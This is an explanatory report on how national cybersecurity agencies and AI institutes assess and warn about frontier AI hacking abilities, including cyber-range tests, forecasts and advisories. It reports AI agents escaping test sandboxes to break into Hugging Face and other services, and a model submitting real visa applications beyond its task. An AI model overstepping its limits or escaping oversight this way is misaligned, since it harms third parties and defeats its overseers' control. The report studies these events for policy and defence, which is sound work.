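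These duties again fall on the victim. They concern the continuity of an essential service, so they would not require a developer to report what its model can do, or that an agent had entered a network it was not meant to. In the example, the NCSC could ask the company for its results and publish advice whether or not it got them, but it would have no legal power to delay the release.

### Germany: powers to examine and to warn

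The BSI has much greater legal powers. A recast BSI Act came into force on 6 December 2025 and renumbered the main ones, so older commentary cites outdated section numbers. The power to examine products moved from section 7a to section 14, and the power to warn the public moved from section 7 to section 13.

Section 14 lets the BSI examine IT products that are on the market or intended for it. The BSI can demand the information it needs from the manufacturer, including technical details. It may publish its findings after giving the manufacturer a chance to comment. It may also tell the public if the manufacturer refuses to cooperate, which could be an effective threat to a company about to launch a product.

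Section 13 allows the BSI to issue warnings that name a product and its manufacturer. It needs sufficient indications that the product endangers IT security, and it normally has to inform the manufacturer first. German courts have ruled on how firm those indications must be.

The words "intends to put there" mean that, in the example, the BSI could begin before the release. It would still face two difficulties. First, a developer that offers its model only through servers in California might argue that it has not put an IT product on the German market. Second, lawmakers had insecure products in mind, and a model that finds flaws in other people's software may be working exactly as its developer intended. The BSI could reply that such a model endangers IT security even if the model itself is secure, and the wording allows that argument.

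The act gives the BSI no general power to forbid a release, but the BSI supervises many companies in important sectors and can order them to improve their security. These companies must send it a first notice of any significant incident within 24 hours. For example, a German hospital group covered by the act would have to report a significant break-in by an AI agent.

### The European Union: ENISA advises, others decide

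In July 2026, ENISA published a paper on frontier AI in which it described its own means as "knowledge sharing, capacity building and awareness raising" (ENISA, 2026). The paper made non-binding recommendations to national authorities, policymakers and defenders on coping with attacks at machine speed. According to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026), the recommendations were not exhaustive and ENISA intended to align them with a forthcoming European Commission action plan.

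A year earlier, ENISA's Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the agency, had considered how much further ENISA should go. The group's opinion, *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), mostly proposed more of the same kind of work: a practical guide to securing AI systems, a risk worksheet for small companies, common measures of AI security, and exercises in which an attacker manipulates a model. It also proposed a structured process for reporting and disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems, and criteria for declaring an "AI cyber emergency". It warned that ENISA would need lasting skills and a strategy to do all this, and could not manage it by adding projects to a work programme. The opinion does not bind ENISA or represent its official position.

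The group's boldest idea, in a passage on evaluation, is a regulator that might work like EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. It could order changes to an AI system already in use, keep the system off the market until the problem was fixed, and publish the lessons. Every AI system operating in the EU would need a declared owner whom the regulator could contact. The group said that ENISA could help develop the concept and supply technical guidance, but not that it should become the regulator.

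The opinion would be of limited help in the example, though, because it is about protecting AI systems from attack. The group left the malicious use of AI to an annex of topics for later papers, and a secure model that is very good at breaking into other systems falls mostly under malicious use.

Beltrán Pardo and colleagues also stressed that ENISA would have to work with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that has powers under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set these enforcement powers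 to start in August 2026.

This is the closest thing in Europe to the aviation model, but it has gaps that matter here. The act does not generally apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, so officials may hear of it before the launch, but their powers are clearest afterwards. The act also defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so the theft of some datasets may not qualify.

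The Cyber Resilience Act covers the software in which a new model finds flaws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. A model's discovery of a flaw does not by itself trigger this duty. Manufacturers report to a national response team and to ENISA through a platform that ENISA runs. Most of their other duties under the Act begin in December 2027. National market authorities, not ENISA, can take an insecure product off the market.

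The EU's data protection authorities have backed plans to strengthen ENISA's mandate in a revised Cybersecurity Act, according to Digital Watch's *EU privacy bodies back cybersecurity overhaul*. A larger mandate would not by itself give the agency authority over AI developers, or the staff to use that authority.

### China: the same authorities warn and regulate

Unlike the NCSC, Chinese authorities combine advice with enforcement. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs a national platform for software vulnerabilities. Both can warn the public about a product and take action against the company behind it.

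Under China's August 2023 rules, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Officials can ask the company to explain its training data and how its algorithm works, and they can suspend the service. The rules don't cover research models that the public cannot use, and European rules mostly don't either. The assessments have also focused more on what a model says, such as politically forbidden or discriminatory content, than on whether it can break into a network. The CAC could stop the release in the example, but it might approve the model without adequately checking its hacking ability.

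Under Chinese rules from 2021, a software maker that learns of a vulnerability in its product has 48 hours to report it to the ministry's platform. People who find flaws generally may not publish them before a patch is available, or give undisclosed ones to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese developer's model found a thousand flaws in common software, the government could learn of many of them before the public did. The American, British and German agencies would depend much more on the developer's willingness to tell them.

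### One planned release under each system

The table applies these powers to the company in the example, and includes the Commerce Department and the European Commission for comparison.

| Body | What it may demand | What it may publish | What it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | Nothing about the model, though it may ask | Warnings and protective measures | Use of the model by federal civilian agencies |
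| NSA (US) | Nothing from the developer by directive, though a contract may require test results | Warnings and guidance | Use of the model on national security systems |
| Commerce Department (US) | Licence applications | Its own assessments | Supply to foreign persons |
| NCSC (UK) | Nothing, though it may ask | Advice and warnings to anyone | Nothing |
| BSI (Germany) | Technical information, if the model counts as an IT product on or intended for the market | Findings, refusals to cooperate, and warnings that name the product | No release, though it can order security measures at companies it supervises |
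| ENISA (EU) | Nothing | Advice and recommendations | Nothing |
| European Commission (EU) | Documents, and access to evaluate the model | Its decisions | Continued supply, once the model is on the market |
| CAC (China) | A security assessment, and an explanation of the data and algorithm | Warnings | The public launch, or the service afterwards |

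## How agencies find out what an AI model can do

Most cybersecurity agencies cannot require anything from a developer before it releases a model, so they depend on what others let them see. Their four sources are tests of the model, disclosures by its developer, reports of incidents, and intelligence about hostile groups. Tests measure what a model can do under conditions the tester chose, and incident reports describe what it did on a real network. Before any victim notices an attack, intelligence may reveal that attackers are preparing to use a capability.

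### Tests by agreement

Testers want access to a model before its release, while there is still time to warn network operators, and without the filters that block hacking requests. An ordinary customer account offers neither, and unless the model's weights are public, only the developer can provide such access.

The US centre gets this access by agreement. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which made five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased.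 (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre.)

Developers often hand over versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists, gives the centre regular feedback. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which presumably lets evaluators use methods they would not show a company. But NIST describes the aim as sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements", and mentions no power to hold back a release.

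The centre, now called CAISSI, is still industry's main government contact for this work, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CISA therefore must get most test results from another department, unless its own staff join an evaluation.

Britain's AISI also relies on developers' cooperation, and it can have little time to test a model before launch. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model a few days later. AISI published its results on 1 December, so network operators read about the test roughly two weeks after customers got the model.

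A third party can also cut off an agency's access to a model. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, AISI lost access to systems it was evaluating, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*.

Agencies can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. The US centre's recent work, as listed by NIST, covers GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. But everyone else, including attackers, gets an open-weight model at the same time as the testers.

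### Disclosures, incidents and intelligence

Developers know things about a model that no visiting tester can learn in four days, such as how its skills changed during training. They publish some of this in a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, dated 17 November, put the model in the company's top risk category for cybersecurity, "Critical". One criterion for that category is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI's results supported the rating. Those results are a useful check because OpenAI wrote the criterion and graded its own model against it.

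CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how developers can give the agency information they would rather not disclose publicly. CISA wrote it with the companies and governments in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, after two exercises in 2024 that rehearsed the response to an AI security incident. Its checklists show what to send, such as a description of the affected AI system and technical traces of the attack. The sender can mark each item to limit who else may see it. CISA then checks the information, combines it with other reports and warns those at risk.

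Sharing under the playbook is voluntary. The playbook covers incidents and vulnerabilities, so little of it would apply to a developer with an alarming test score but no incident. Meta or OpenAI could have used the playbook in the summer of 2026 to tell CISA about a break-in by their agents.

Incidents provide evidence that is hard to get in a laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents combined exposed credentials with zero-days in the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents faced a real company, whose staff noticed them and shut them out. But a single incident gives no success rate, because outsiders don't know how often similar agents tried and failed. The details also come from the companies involved. Soon after the break-in, outside researchers told Scientific American that they could not fully assess the failure without more information from OpenAI. OpenAI published much more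 the following month, but it chose what to include.

The NCSC gets intelligence on attackers through GCHQ, and security companies see some of the same activity on their customers' networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends*, published on 30 October 2026, described intruders who had repurposed ARTEX and similar testing software. The NCSC reported the same pattern in Britain three and a half weeks later. Outsiders have some basis for trusting such a finding when a company and an agency both publish it, but they usually have no basis for trusting an agency's secret reports.

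### A cyber range test, step by step

AISI's early hacking tests were mostly capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a single system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A model that can break into one system may still be unable to get through a whole network. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to get through from start to finish.

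"The Last Ones" is a range that simulates an attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The builders set up a network of virtual machines with a protected database at the far end. They plant weaknesses along the way, so that 32 steps lead from the entrance to the data.
2. The testers connect the model to a program that can run commands on a machine inside the network. The machine has Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hundreds of hacking tools.
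3. They give the model its goal, which is to copy sensitive data out of the database.
4. The model writes down its reasoning and a command. The program runs the command and returns the output, and the model decides what to try next. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times.
5. If all goes well, the model maps the network, exploits a flaw, steals a password and uses it to enter the next machine. At some points it has to take a piece of software apart to learn how it works.
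6. The run ends when the model has the data or has used up its budget of up to 100 million tokens. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. When the record of the run grows too long for the model to read, the program condenses it.
7. The testers score how far the model got, using nine milestones that group the 32 steps, and then start again with a fresh copy of the network.

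The model starts inside the network, as if an employee had already opened a malicious attachment. The range therefore measures what an intruder could do after getting in, but not the ability to break in.

The token budget strongly affects the score. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power spent on a run. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, for example, would add roughly as much progress as increasing it from 10 million to 100 million. Performance did not level off within the budgets tested.

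### The first ranges fall

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant. Both ranges were small networks without defenders. AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI also uses a set of shorter tasks to track the pace of progress. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

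By that point the measure was close to its limit. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, so the exact doubling time is uncertain. Data from METR, a non-profit that does similar measurements for software engineering, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. The similar results make it less likely that the trend comes from AISI's choice of tasks.

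### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next range to last longer. Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC advised on the work and reviewed the design. The builders followed many of the practices that agencies recommend to real companies, and did not plant a route to the data. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose is to find out whether a model can discover an attack path on its own and exploit it.

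AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. An unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth run.

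| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
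| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |

Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months people had spent building the range, rather than with the time a team of human attackers would need to solve it, which nobody has published.

How the models got in may matter more than how fast they did it, because fixing every known weakness gives less protection against an attacker who can look for unknown ones. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools. It called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before.

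### What a dozen runs can show

A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs may still fail sometimes. Suppose it has the same probability *p* of solving the range in every run, independently of the other runs. The chance of 12 successes in a row is then *p*¹². If *p* were just under 74%, this would happen about 2.5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. The 95% interval for the model's success rate therefore runs from about 74% to 100%.

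For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of about 7% would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such experiments, and a model with a rate of about 65% would succeed three or fewer times just as rarely. Any rate in between is reasonably consistent with the data.

With intervals this wide, the results on The Last Ones are weak evidence that Mythos Preview (6 of 10) is better at it than GPT-5.5 (3 of 10). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about 37% of comparisons with nine successes in total. The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is much too large to be explained by chance, although Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

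Even the low end of an interval can worry a defender. An attacker with a 7% chance of success per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the failures don't alert anyone. At $168 a run, ten attempts would cost $1,680.

### What no interval covers

The intervals describe the success rate on one network. Running the same model 12 times on Zero Energy gives a good idea of how it performs there but a poor idea of how it would perform on other networks. Other tests give less uniform results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation on real software and hardware by Irregular, the company whose test environments had been left open that summer. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones.

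Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no defenders were watching the network, so the test did not measure whether the models could have stayed hidden or kept their access once somebody noticed them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because simpler settings have become too easy for the models. Such tests are harder and more expensive to build, and the results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

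The range also had no cloud systems and no real users, so the result could overstate or understate how well the model would do against a real company. A real company has more machines, which makes its network harder for an intruder to navigate, but it also has employees who reuse passwords and click on malicious links, and forgotten accounts that are still open.

A configuration mistake by the testers gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they were in effect already inside. The 12 successes are therefore better evidence about an intruder who already has a foothold than about one starting from the open internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, to distinguish breaking in from moving around afterwards.

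Finally, the testers ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Customers of the public version face refusals and monitoring, so the results don't show how likely that version is to break into a hospital's network. They are more useful as a forecast of what open-weight models may be able to do. AISI found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and it later measured a smaller gap. It does not know whether they will match the frontier's most recent gains. If they do, people will be able to run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

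AISI treats the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that passes every run may be capable of more. That is right about the model's skill, but its success rate could still be lower against a well-defended company, and only a test with defenders could show whether it would be. The NCSC nevertheless gave new advice on the day AISI published the result, which is reasonable because its readers need months to change their networks.

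### From evidence to "highly likely"

A test result covers one model, but ministers and company boards want to know about the threat as a whole. In the UK, a team called NCSC Assessment writes assessments of that wider threat. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028, lists the team's sources as classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. The team also consults experts in government, industry and partner countries.

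No formula turns this material into a probability. Analysts weigh it, agree on how probable an event is and pick the matching phrase from a scale used across British intelligence assessment. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office that sets standards for government analysts, maintains the scale:

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
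| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the bands are deliberate, so that analysts don't argue over whether something is 36% or 37% probable when the evidence could never settle it. A minister who knows the scale also won't read "likely" as 90% when the analyst meant 60%. Readers who don't know it will probably take "unlikely" to mean they can ignore the danger, although "unlikely" events should happen about three times in ten.

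A grade gives the probability of an event but not the strength of the evidence for it. An analyst could call something "highly likely" because of an intercepted plan or a general trend, and readers of the public version usually can't tell which.

### Three forecasts and what followed

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The forecast is hard to check because the agency's incident totals don't show how many attackers used AI or whether it made a difference. Between its 2024 and 2025 reviews, the number of incidents in which the agency stepped in barely changed, from 430 to 429, but the number it classed as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204, which fits the forecast.

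According to the same assessment, it was "highly likely" that only groups with good training data, expertise and money could make sophisticated use of AI, and such uses were unlikely before 2025. That was sensible when an attacker seemed to need a specially trained model, but by autumn 2026 intruders were using ready-made agent software and cheap open models. This does not prove the assessment wrong, because it covered only the near term, but anyone still relying on it would have wrongly focused on well-resourced groups.

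The May 2025 assessment was more accurate on its main point, the importance of AI that finds and exploits vulnerabilities, which Mythos Preview confirmed within a year. It also judged that AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, a gap that was already down to days.

Its judgement that fully automated, advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027 is harder to assess. At first the evidence supported it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but people still made the key decisions. The later evidence is less clear, because no attacker had sent the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attackers' agents that the NCSC described that November may have been too crude to count as advanced.

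On a strict reading, the forecast had not clearly failed by early December 2026. Even a clear failure would be weak evidence against the analysts, because events with a probability of 25% to 35% happen fairly often. Judging the NCSC's accuracy would take dozens of graded forecasts with outcomes defined in advance. But where its AI forecasts look wrong, they mostly underestimated the speed of change. AISI, which has its own test data, also had to raise its forecasts repeatedly during 2026.

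It is too early to judge the forecasts from autumn 2026. In its annual review, the NCSC rated faster and larger-scale attacks "highly likely" and a fundamental change in attackers' goals "unlikely". The agency also warned in November that Britain was facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* states this without giving a likelihood, whereas Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reported that the country "could" be hit by 2028. The difference matters to a water company deciding how much to spend. A definition of "AI-powered" would also help, since by 2028 most attackers will probably use AI for something.

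### A secret test that outsiders could not check

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that intelligence agencies had tested the model together with Anthropic and that it identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

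The two accounts have very different implications. If the model only found flaws, the agencies got a list of repairs, which is what such tests are for. If it broke into almost all of the systems, some of the best-protected networks in the world might not withstand an attacker with a similar tool. Warner's version reached the public third-hand, from the testers through Rudd and then Warner, and the official's version was anonymous. The dispute was over what the classified test added. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the model's skill was not in dispute, because AISI had already found it substantially better at hacking than any model it had tested before.

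The claim changed further as people repeated it. Posts on social media said that an AI system had hacked the NSA, and Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explained that the agency had used Mythos to probe its own networks. Accounts of the setting also varied. Security Affairs, citing The Economist, placed the remark at a hearing of the Intelligence Committee.

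The NSA has good reason not to publish a list of flaws in classified systems, because a hostile state could use it. But outsiders don't need that list to judge the result. Without revealing any flaws, the NSA could have said how many systems it tested, what access the model had at the start, whether people helped it, whether defenders were watching and what counted as breaking in. AISI published most of these facts about Zero Energy and disclosed its own configuration mistake.

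## The kinds of public statement an agency can make

Once an agency has learned something about an AI system, it has to decide whom to tell, how much evidence to show them and whether to advise or to order. Most official statements on AI belong to one of six kinds. Suppose criminals start using AI agents to break into the servers that employees use to log in from home. An agency could issue:

- a threat assessment, with its analysts' judgement of how likely such attacks are to spread over the next few years
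- an advisory, with the affected versions of the server software, the traces that the attackers leave and the patch to install
- good-practice guidance on how to run any login server safely, whoever attacks it
- a joint call to action, in which the heads of several agencies urge company boards to treat the danger as urgent
- a product warning, in which the agency names the server's manufacturer and advises customers to avoid the product or take precautions
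- a binding directive, in which it orders government bodies to patch or disconnect their servers by a certain date

| Kind | Usual readers | How specific | Evidence the reader sees | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Ministers, boards, planners | Trends over several years | Graded judgements, few sources | None |
| Advisory | Administrators | One flaw or campaign | Technical details, often with references | None |
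| Good-practice guidance | People who build or run a type of system | One type of technology | Reasons and references to standards | None directly |
| Joint call to action | Executives | Broad | Mostly the standing of those who sign it | None |
| Product warning | Customers and the public | One product and its maker | The grounds for concern, in varying detail | Customers may ignore it, but the agency may need a legal basis to issue it |
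| Binding directive | Government bodies | Required actions and dates | Varies | Its addressees must comply |

Guidance has no direct legal effect, but a court or an insurer might still use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A directive can also influence organisations it doesn't bind. In a November 2026 alert on AI-driven attacks, CISA recommended that all organisations use its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to decide which security updates to install first. Federal civilian agencies must follow the directive, but a hospital can choose whether to use its method.

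The agencies' own labels don't reliably reflect these differences. An "alert", "information sheet" or blog post may combine a forecast with practical advice, so it is more useful to ask who is supposed to do what, and by when.

### May: expect agents to surprise you

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, good-practice guidance from six agencies in the Five Eyes countries. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that were starting to use AI agents in important systems. NSA (2026) lists the five groups of risk that they described:

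- An agent with too many permissions does more damage if someone takes control of it.
- An insecure design or set-up creates weaknesses of its own.
- An agent may pursue its goal in a way that its owner did not intend, deceive people or show abilities that nobody expected.
- Connections between agents and other systems give attackers more ways in and make failures harder to follow.
- When an agent's workings are opaque, it is hard to establish who is accountable for what it did.

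The agencies told adopters to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and therefore to introduce them in stages, keep people in charge of them and deny them broad access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems. An organisation can follow this advice without understanding the model. For example, a hospital can withhold the password to its patient records from an agent even though it has no good way to test whether the agent will ever deceive it.

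Some of the advice was for people who design and build agents, and the same precautions would have suited the AI developers' own laboratories. The first sign of the trouble at OpenAI that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face appeared less than two weeks after the announcement.

### June: "not years, it is months"

The heads of the same six agencies took a much more urgent tone on 22 June in Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page joint call to action for boards and executives. They thought frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

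The signatories did not say exactly what would have happened by the end of those months, and readers interpreted the statement differently. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that hacking abilities like those of the most advanced restricted models would become broadly available to the public within the year. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, took it as support for the view that China was months or even weeks from matching American frontier AI. The signatories had not mentioned a public release or China.

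They also cited no sources and gave no probabilities, although the NCSC, one of the six agencies, grades the judgements in its assessments. Secrecy can explain only part of this. Anthropic had already described what Mythos Preview could do, and AISI had published test results, so the agencies could have cited public evidence without exposing intelligence.

The practical part was clearer. The signatories asked leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install patches faster, deal with systems that no longer receive updates, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse for a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this was new. CyberScoop made the same point more critically, describing the advice as largely unchanged for decades.

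Old advice can still be right, and a call to action serves a different purpose from a technical advisory. A board does not need a precise estimate of the risk to approve replacing an obsolete server, and an IT manager who has repeatedly asked for the money may get it after six agency heads call such servers "strategic liabilities". The lack of evidence matters more when the board has to choose between this danger and others, because it cannot use the statement to compare them.

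The word "months" also made the forecast hard to check. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the statement, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that had begun in September. The timeframe was loose enough that a reader could have called the statement a false alarm in August and a good forecast in December.

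### After Hugging Face: lessons for testers and bystanders

Singapore's advisory on the Hugging Face intrusion was much more specific. It came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and is not the country's national cybersecurity agency. *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* reconstructed the attack from three public accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and listed all three so that readers could check them. IMDA had no independent evidence, so the advisory could be only as complete as the companies' disclosures. Those disclosures had grown since July, and by the time of the advisory OpenAI had reported that its agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

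IMDA made four recommendations to organisations that run and test agents and seven to organisations that use or host models on AI platforms, although the problem had started with a test. It advised the first group to treat an agent as untrusted software, secure everything the agent can reach and record all its actions. It advised the second group to limit what uploaded data can trigger and make sure that one stolen credential does not give access to the whole network.

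IMDA recommended that commercial models block large volumes of requests that contain real attack commands. This should hinder attackers, but it can also hinder investigators. Hugging Face's investigators had run into this kind of filter when they tried to analyse the intrusion. IMDA therefore also advised testers to keep an open-weight model on their own machines for investigations. That is sensible for a company with suitable hardware and staff, but a small victim may have neither.

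The NCSC also responded to that summer's incidents with advice for organisations that deploy agents, although the best-known incidents had happened while developers and their contractors were testing models. In August it recommended isolating high-risk agents, giving each one its own identity and short-lived credentials, and having a person ready to intervene, according to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*. The agency also warned organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards.

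### September: protecting American models from copying

In September, CISA, the NSA and the FBI asked AI developers to act, but mainly to protect the developers' own products. Their advisory was about knowledge distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is an ordinary technique when a company applies it to its own models. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies accused Chinese companies of using it on an industrial scale to copy American models, in breach of the developers' terms of service. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The allegedly copied models included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

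The agencies were warning developers about some of their customers, although naming companies made the advisory look like a warning to the public to avoid a product. They asked American AI companies to look for accounts with suspicious patterns of use and to share what they found with cloud providers and companies that resell access to models. CISA also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, so that a model trained on those answers would learn less. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying might then receive worse answers without knowing it.

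CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged companies to take "immediate steps" and warned that the copying threatened to close the gap between Chinese and American AI. This concern is mostly about economic and strategic competition. The measures may also help network defenders, because copying can spread hacking capabilities to models with weaker safeguards. However, the advisory did not ask developers to find out how dangerous their own models were.

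### October: the agencies turn to the developers

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST (through CAISSI, its AI testing centre), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), good-practice guidance on what developers should do to stop their agents from harming others. It is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models.

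The agencies use the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and, in doing so, breaks the limits or escapes the oversight that its operator imposed. SI stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's preferred term for AI. The definition excludes cases where the agent was following an instruction planted by an attacker, as in prompt injection.

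Under the definition, an incident can count even if no outsider is harmed, so a developer cannot dismiss an escape merely because the agent damaged nothing. An incident can also count if the agent exploited a person's mistake, so the break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably qualify.

The definition also covers conduct unrelated to hacking. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model at Anthropic that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no breach of its systems, so an agency that counted only cyber incidents might have overlooked the case.

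NIST, NSA and CISA arranged their ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They advise developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, tell it plainly where the task ends, monitor it, keep the evidence if something goes wrong and be able to stop it quickly. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the test environment. They should also define "near misses", events that could easily have become incidents, and decide in advance how serious each type is. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. If they were right, near misses could reveal far more about the problem than the few publicly known break-ins.

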